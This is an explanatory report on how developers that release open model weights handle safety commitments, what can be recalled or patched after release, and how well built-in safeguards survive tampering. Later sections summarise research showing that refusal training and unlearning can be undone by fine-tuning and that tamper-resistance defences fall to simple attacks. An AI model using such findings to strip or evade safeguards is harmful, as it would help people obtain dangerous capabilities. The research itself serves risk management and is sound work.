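# Safety Commitments and External Oversight at Frontier AI Developers That Release Model Weights

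## Open weights, safety frameworks and who publishes what

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, or models close to them. Some of these companies keep their models on servers they control and sell access. Others publish a model as files that anyone can download, run and alter, which gives the developer much less control over how it is used. Companies of both kinds have promised to test their models for severe risks and to hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. These promises differ a good deal in what they say and when they were made, and outsiders can check some more thoroughly than others.

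### What a download contains

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training sets. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the parameters that define how a model behaves. Finding good values for the weights takes enormous computing power, but copying them takes only disk space and bandwidth. Anyone who has the weights, plus the comparatively short code that describes how the parts of the model fit together, can run the model without asking the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its weights and behaviour.

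The files can be very large. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about three terabytes, far more than a laptop can run. A typical download also includes a configuration file, a tokenizer (the table used to split text into the units the model processes), a licence and a model card, in which the developer describes the model. It usually leaves out the training data and the full training code.

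An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and code are public. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", but the name is wrong for most of them. Open source software comes with source that other people can change and use to rebuild the program, whereas nobody can retrain a model from scratch with the weights alone, or look up what its developer trained it on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, uses "open-weight" for this reason. It treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence, and cites the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation, which have each published a scheme for judging it.

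An open-weight licence may forbid certain uses, but such a clause can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### From hosted access to public weights

Hosted models are at the restrictive end of the range. Users can reach them only through servers run by the developer or its partners, either on a website or through an API, which lets other software send requests. Anthropic's Claude models work this way.

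A gated download lies in between, with the developer giving the weights only to people who apply or identify themselves. Meta released its first Llama model this way in February 2023, and within two weeks someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. At the open end, the developer posts the weights on a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope that distributes weights or runs open-weight models for others. Hugging Face carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count. Many models on such sites are derivatives, meaning fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies of someone else's release.

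A model can move along this range through a staged release, in which the developer opens access in steps, for example to vetted testers, then through an API, then as downloadable weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on that date, so K3.1 Pro was only a hosted model for twelve days.

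Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Krywko (2026) observed in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run K3 on their own machines, spreading it well beyond Moonshot's. Users benefit too, because a hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model without sending its data elsewhere, and no supplier can change or retire the copy it uses. Some safety research, such as the study of how a model computes its answers internally, requires access to the weights.

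Whether a developer releases a model's weights also determines which protections it can use. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and these built-in safeguards are part of the weights, so downloaded copies include them. A developer that hosts a model can also add guardrails by filtering requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse and banning particular users. These guardrails depend on control over access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are public, nobody can apply such guardrails to every copy, and people who hold the weights can often reverse the refusal training easily. Many open-weight models are also available through their developer's own API, but guardrails there only cover use through that API.

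### Who releases strong weights

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and four other Chinese developers belong on any list of the main releasers:

- **Z.ai**, formerly Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
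- **DeepSeek** released V4-Pro in April. By October it also had a newer model, V4.1-Flash-1017, which Franzen lists among those that K3.1 Pro overtook.
- **Alibaba** released Qwen 3.5 in February and previewed Qwen 3.8, a model of 2.4 trillion parameters, in July.
- **MiniMax** released M2.5 in February, as Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, records.

The leading American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also releases model weights. The main European developer that does so is Mistral, in Paris.

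Four large American companies release weights more selectively. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best GPT and Gemini models private and publish weights for smaller models, called gpt-oss and Gemma. Meta became known for openness by releasing the Llama series, up to Llama 4 in 2025. The chipmaker Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models.

Developers known for openness also withhold the weights of some models. In 2025, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service, and Mistral did the same with Mistral Medium 3. Amazon sells its Nova models only as a service. A company's reputation is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model's weights are public.

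### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are months behind closed models, though the exact gap depends on the test and the start date used to measure it. If they were years behind, publishing them would add little to what people could already do, and their developers' safety policies would matter less.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in general ability using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available hosted model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December, 29 days after the weights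 were published, it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, at 323, was 177 days behind, and the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

These lags are measured between public releases. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the best existing model could be longer.

Other measurements of general ability give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) used its own composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In 2024 it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. So the gap shrank a great deal up to 2025, but there is little sign that it has shrunk further since.

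An average can also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. They trailed by about seven months on an Epoch test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even where the instructions were well defined.

Cybersecurity has had the closest attention because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is immediately useful to attackers. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. That version uses about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to break into a system. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157,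 released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By October, the top hosted models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison came before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

In July 2026 AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, reported a gap of four to seven months between open-weight and hosted models. It used two kinds of tests that it ran itself. In the first, it gave models 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert level, and let them try each one five times. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best hosted models of four months earlier. The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into without human help. One range is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as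 Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

AISI gives the range result less weight because it comes from a smaller set of tests than the short-task result. The ranges also have no active defenders, as a real network would. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrated them slightly. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

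The two cybersecurity estimates are closer than they look. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 was announced. If Epoch had counted from the August announcement, its scores would give a lag of roughly four to five months, well inside AISI's range.

The lag gives defenders time to use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before models of similar strength circulate without guardrails. But it measures only relative capability, and a model that trails by half a year can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

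### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what limits it sets and what it will do when a model reaches one of them. Many frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards or a decision not to release the model. A threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

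Such documents became common after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks.

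The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty. It mentions model weights only as something to protect before release, and sets no conditions for publishing them. A developer that releases weights has to work out for itself what it means to keep risks below a threshold when it will no longer control the model.

The original sixteen signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), but not Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. The UK government had added more organisations by February 2025, but in late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, still listed Alibaba and DeepSeek as non-signatories.

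Signing a safety commitment did not guarantee that a developer had a substantial safety framework. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a policy for moderating user inputs, with no testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta had a framework but released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it.

"Less-governed developer" is shorthand for a company that has no published framework, has only a very recent one, or has had little outside checking. The term describes only the public record, since a company may test its models carefully and publish nothing. It applies to companies in several countries. Based on evidence from 2025, it fitted Mistral in France and Meta in the United States, the latter because it had had little outside checking. In China it fits DeepSeek, which published its first conditions for releasing weights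 only in early December 2026.

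## What can be corrected, withdrawn or halted after release

A developer may learn only after release that people are misusing its model, or that the model has a flaw nobody caught in testing. Its options then depend mainly on whether outsiders already have the weights. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) draws the line at the point when the public can download them. Until then, the developer can update its filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. These steps don't affect copies on other people's machines.

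The table compares six controls. A "downloaded copy" here is one that somebody outside the developer runs on machines they own or rent.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing misuse | The developer can record requests and search them for abuse. | The developer sees nothing. Whoever runs the copy may keep records. |
| Banning a user | The developer closes the account, though the user may open another. | The developer has no account to close. A cloud company can still drop a customer who rents its machines. |
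| Patching a flaw | One change covers every later request. | The developer can publish a corrected version, which each operator may install or ignore. |
| Rolling back a version | The developer switches its service to an earlier version. | Each operator chooses its own version and can keep the faulty one. |
| Withdrawing the model | The developer and its partners switch it off. | The developer can delete its download page. Existing copies keep working. |
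| Obeying a government order | The developer can cut off some or all users within hours. | The developer can comply only for its own service and its own download page. |

### The controls one at a time

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could watch for misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this data helps the company study and counter jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. The company admitted that the policy was a real disadvantage with customers.

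Requests to a downloaded model never reach the developer. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect signals it could use instead. It can watch for abuse of similar hosted models and assume that people are trying the same things with downloaded ones. It can also examine publicly posted derivatives and share incident reports with other companies. Developers can put hidden marks in a model's output or weights so that investigators can trace text or a derivative back to its source, but these marks are harder to keep intact once people can change the weights. All of this gives a developer a rough idea of how people misuse its model, but doesn't show who is doing it.

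Developers must be able to detect misuse in order to ban it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, which lets them detect the attempt and revoke the fine-tuned model. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights does so in private, and the developer has nothing to revoke.

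A developer can often patch a hosted model without changing its weights, for example by changing a filter in front of the model, and the change applies to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to a downloaded model works only if the people running copies choose to adopt it. Many will, since businesses have reasons to want a safer or more accurate version, but someone exploiting the flaw has a strong reason to keep the old version.

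Derivatives make patching harder still. In a talk on model reuse, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) classified the links between models on Hugging Face. About half were fine-tunes, a third were adapters (small files of extra weights that load on top of a base model), 10% were compressed copies and 4% were merges. Correcting a base model doesn't automatically correct any of these. Whoever made a fine-tune has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights, and many makers of small derivatives will have stopped maintaining them.

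Rolling back to an earlier version is the only control that gives users more power with a downloaded model than with a hosted one. If an update makes a model worse at some task, an operator who kept the old files can return to them the same day, while a customer of a hosted model has to wait for the developer to roll it back. However, the developer can't roll back copies that other people have downloaded.

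### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a hosted model on a government's order, which shows how quickly it can happen.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

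The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Within hours, Claude's landing page listed Fable 5 as unavailable. Less powerful Claude models stayed online (Fortune, 2026).

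The government used export control law, which lets a state require a licence before certain goods or technology go to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of these powers in this way. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic.

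By Anthropic's account, a report by researchers at Amazon led to the suspension. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot, could do both. Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look minor. If its tests are right, though, people could still get the ability described in the report from other models, including Kimi K2.7, whose released weights no American order could recall.

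Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and sends only that request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found them extremely strong.

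On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly nineteen days after the letter.

The episode involved four of the six controls in the table: Anthropic obeyed an order, withdrew a model, patched it, and sent some requests back to an earlier version. This was possible because Anthropic and its cloud partners held all the copies. Anthropic called the withdrawal a misunderstanding. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a process. It also objected to "recalling" a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak.

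### Three meanings of "halt"

If Anthropic had put the weights on a public site on 9 June, people in many countries could have had complete copies by the time the letter arrived three days later. If the files were as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro's, about three terabytes, the download would take just under seven hours on a one-gigabit connection. Anthropic could have closed its own service and deleted the download page, which would have made the files harder to get for anyone who had not yet downloaded them. Foreign nationals who already had copies could have kept using them. The new classifier would not have applied to those copies because it runs on Anthropic's servers.

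Whether such a model can still be "halted" depends on what the word means.

- **The developer stops its own service.** This is always possible. Moonshot could switch off its API for K3.1 Pro at any time, and everyone who relies on that API would lose access.
- **Every copy stops.** A developer can do this only while it and its partners hold all the copies. Publication ends that power for good, and so would a theft of the weights.
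- **One operator switches off the copy it runs.** This remains as easy as before. A hospital that finds its downloaded model giving dangerous advice can shut it down without asking anyone.

The only power that release removes completely is the power to stop every copy. A government can still order a company to stop running a model, and many companies would obey. But it would have to find each operator separately, and those it most wants to stop are likely to be the hardest to find. Some developers have also promised to pause developing future models if risks grow too high, but a pause would not affect models that people already have.

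Researchers have proposed that developers could keep some control over released weights by encrypting them so that a chip can use them only after an authorised decryption step. Tse and colleagues list this among methods that nobody has demonstrated at the scale of frontier models. Encryption would also remove much of the reason for publishing the weights, since users would again need permission to run the model.

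### Removing a model from hosting platforms

Once a developer has lost control of the copies, the main remaining points of control, according to Tse and colleagues, are hosting platforms and businesses that run models for others. A platform can delete a model, require people to identify themselves before downloading it, or look for derivatives with the safeguards removed.

Deleting weights from a hosting site stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies, which anyone who has one can upload elsewhere. Meta's first Llama weights spread over a file-sharing network that had no staff who could remove them. Platforms are also subject to different governments, so ModelScope may not have to obey a demand that Hugging Face would.

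Derivatives are also hard to find. A platform that removes a model under its original name may still carry hundreds of versions under other names, and MAIAM notes that a model's creator generally knows nothing about the derivatives' safeguards or where people have deployed them. Some methods can identify a derivative's base model, but a determined uploader can defeat them.

Takedowns are probably most useful in the first hours and against casual users. Someone curious about a dangerous derivative may give up if the first search finds nothing. A group planning an attack would have a reason to keep its own copy.

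### Licences and what happens to them

A developer can also try to control its model through the licence. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses from the law firm Cooley, describes terms they may encounter in open-weight licences. Some limit commercial use or usage volume, some forbid particular purposes, and some prohibit using the model to train a competitor. The licence for Mistral's Devstral 2, which Willison called "janky", gives no rights to companies above a certain monthly revenue.

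Licence terms give a company more reason to comply than an anonymous criminal, who has little, because the developer can threaten to sue the company and its customers may ask whether it has permission to use the model. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) judged responsible-use licences, which forbid purposes such as surveillance and disinformation, to be useful for stating expectations but insufficient on their own to govern harm.

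Most of the popular models have few restrictions on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 top models used permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which come from ordinary software and allow almost any use. Another 17.8% had custom licences that include rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the total, came with a separate use policy. Apache 2.0 also grants its rights irrevocably, so a developer that regrets releasing a model under it can't legally withdraw permission from people who already have the model.

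When a licence restricts use, the restriction may disappear as people make derivatives of the model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. They collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted just over a million links showing which model came from which. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences contained ethical restrictions on use, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten generations. A fine-tune of the original is one generation away, and a compressed copy of that fine-tune is two. A program checked whether each licence text still contained a restriction, and was right 95% of the time on 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled.

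The share of descendant models that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations. At that rate, if all models showed the restriction at first, roughly one in five would still show it after three generations. The pattern was broadly similar for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

Xu and colleagues also asked, more broadly, whether an outsider could tell from public records what terms, strict or permissive, applied to a model. After one generation, an outsider could do so for only 38% of the descendants. The figure was sometimes above half between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon", the depth at which at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence to determine their terms. Raising or lowering that cut-off by ten percentage points moved the horizon by at most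 one generation.

The restriction disappears because it isn't part of the weights. When someone fine-tunes a model, its abilities carry over automatically, but the licence appears on the new model's page only if the uploader puts it there. Ordinary software, by contrast, usually refers to the packages it needs by name, so anyone can look up their terms. Xu and colleagues traced the GPL, a strict software licence, through Python packages and found that its restrictiveness fell by more than half over two steps, then levelled off rather than continuing towards zero.

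A platform could lengthen the horizon by changing its upload rules. In a simulation, Xu and colleagues tried a rule that copied restrictions down from a model's ancestors. It had no effect on the horizon until the platform enforced it on more than half of the undocumented models, because many model families had no ancestor with stated terms to copy. Requiring every uploader to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. With three-quarters of the undocumented models covered, the average horizon rose from seven generations to about twenty, although individual runs varied widely.

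The study covers only one platform at one time, and its figures describe public evidence without establishing which restrictions are legally binding. A restriction can bind the maker of a derivative who fails to mention it, and one listed on a model's page may be unenforceable. Even so, people can hardly follow a licence if they have no way of knowing it exists.

Licence terms are also lost when people build models into applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from Hugging Face to software on GitHub and found that licences written for machine learning, including those that ban uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. Permissive licences, traced from training data through to application, survived 95.1% of the time.

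### Hardware and cloud providers

Very large models are expensive to run, which limits who can misuse them. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes. At one byte per parameter, storing the weights of a model with three trillion parameters takes 22 of these chips, which requires three standard eight-chip servers. The model needs more memory for the text it is processing.

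Compression reduces the number of chips needed. Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the weights less precise. At four bits per parameter the same model fits on 11 chips, and at two bits it fits on six, within a single server. Stronger compression usually makes the model worse, and at two bits the damage can be noticeable. Compressed copies of popular models are easy to find, so most users don't have to compress the weights themselves.

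Smaller models need far less hardware. In November, Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. The model's 27 billion parameters take up about 14 gigabytes at four bits each. Hardware requirements therefore limit the use of the very largest open-weight models but have almost no effect on the use of smaller ones.

Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes computing power and expertise. But they add that different kinds of user help one another, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for less skilled people to use. Those people still need machines to run it on, but they can rent them.

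Cloud companies have some power over downloaded models. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers through its own API can add guardrails and ban users, much as the original developer could. A company that only rents out machines may not see which model a customer has loaded or what the customer asks it, but it can still check who the customer is and respond to complaints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to firms that provide access.

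Some people in Washington want to go further. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Liability could lead the large American cloud providers to drop a model, which would make it less convenient to use, but people with their own hardware or an account at a foreign provider could still run it.

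### Where export controls can still work

The Fable 5 order worked because Anthropic controlled access. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from that order and argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place, such as a factory or a data centre, where a few parties control what passes through. Published weights have no chokepoint because anyone with a copy can pass it on.

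A government could require a licence before a developer publishes a model's weights, just as it can for a sensitive machine. For American developers, this raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and advises including free-speech protections in any licensing system either way. American licensing would also not directly affect Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, which publish from China.

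The United States has tried to control weights before. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Computing power is a more practical target, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the Diffusion Rule, also sets new rules for renting chips remotely. They apply to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. These data centres need a licence for advanced American chips and must check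 who owns and controls their customers. The rules take effect on 19 November 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The stated aim is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models. If that works, it could delay the next strong open-weight release from China, which no rule about published weights can do. It would do little about models already released. A rule about large supplies of computing power probably wouldn't cover someone who rents a server or two, and it doesn't apply to customers in most countries.

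An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls on the open models themselves would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access in any useful sense. The controls would also do nothing about misuse inside the country. An article in Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but concludes that developers should reduce the risks before release. That seems right given how little anyone can do afterwards, although it is unclear how much developers can learn from tests beforehand.

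### The case for a model nobody can recall

The developer's loss of control over released weights also protects users. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, people who had done nothing wrong lost a tool they had started to build on, with a few hours' notice at most. Foreign companies had no say in the order and could not appeal it. A company running a comparable model from its own copy of the weights could have kept using it despite the order.

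Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that by the time the Fable 5 controls ended, the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A ministry or university outside the United States might reasonably conclude that access to the best American models depends on decisions in Washington that it can't predict. According to another article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws, and the article warns that they will turn to Chinese models if American developers stop publishing weights.

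A company can also raise its prices or leave a country for its own reasons. Neither affects people who have downloaded the model weights, provided they can pay for the hardware and keep it running.

Nobody has found a way to give the ministry this security without also giving it to the criminal. How much that matters for a particular model depends on what the model can do and on how much of its training to refuse dangerous requests survives a determined attempt to remove it.

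## Which safeguards survive when anyone can change the weights

Only safeguards built into a model come with every downloaded copy, so the risk that remains after release depends partly on how much money and skill it takes to remove them. Tamper resistance is how well these safeguards withstand deliberate changes to the weights.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The paper adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal difficult. Researchers usually measure that difficulty by how much extra training an attacker needs, counted in tokens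 (the words and word fragments that a model processes) or in steps (each of which adjusts the weights once).

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should respond to lower levels of dangerous ability in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because guardrails reduce some of the hosted model's risk. How much lower depends on which built-in safeguards still work after someone changes the weights.

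### Refusal training and the safety gap

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. There is little reason to expect the change to last when someone else can train the model further.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous capability refusals can hide. They tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the safeguards. They recorded how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how well it did on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber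 attacks. Multiplying the two results gives a rough score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards.

With safeguards on, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Without them, the models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If compliance rises from 5% to 95%, the score (accuracy multiplied by compliance) rises from 0.04 to 0.81 for a model with 85% accuracy, but only from 0.03 to 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy. Removing safeguards therefore raises the score more for larger models, because they answer more of the questions correctly. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

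With safeguards on, the WMDP score stayed roughly flat as the models got larger, so a developer who tested only the finished product would miss the growing danger. The score is only a rough guide, since a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in WMDP. The study also covered only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

Refusals can also disappear by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken them. A company might adapt a model to its own documents and publish the result without realising that it now answers requests the original refused. Fine-tunes are common on Hugging Face, so people have many opportunities to make this mistake.

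### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. In one widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the model a little further so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays close to what it was. Unlearning ought to last longer than refusal training, because prompts can't extract knowledge the model no longer contains.

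But much of the knowledge is still in the weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, applied RMU to a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. Its accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would give 25%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, after removing the life-science material, and accuracy rose back to 78.3%. The fine-tuning can have taught the model very little biology, so most of that knowledge must have still been there after RMU.

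*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly describes tests in which unlearning and refusal training did not differ meaningfully in robustness. Both mostly obscured knowledge, which fine-tuning on a small dataset could quickly restore.

Researchers have since developed unlearning methods that are harder to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents one, but warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. Its experiments tested whether retraining the model could bring the knowledge back, but not whether clever prompts or compression could.

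### Training a model to resist tampering

During training, some developers simulate attempts to fine-tune away a model's safeguards and try to adjust the weights so that these attempts make less progress. If the simulations resemble real attacks, the safeguards should hold up better after release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind and reported that it was the first to withstand the demanding attacks in its tests.

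Later tests undercut that result. In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a study of how durable this method and a similar one, RepNoise, were. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude from it that small differences in an attacker's training settings can be enough to remove supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the 2024 method also made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

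Developers designed fine-tuning defences on the assumption that an attacker would need to fine-tune a model to make it harmful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that models already contain a good deal of harmful knowledge from their original training, so attackers may not need to teach them anything. In the paper's tests on protected models, simpler, well-known methods raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three collections of harmful requests.

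Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences over several years and have often tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many attacks and measurements in one toolkit so that others can compare defences using the same tests.

### Filtering the training data

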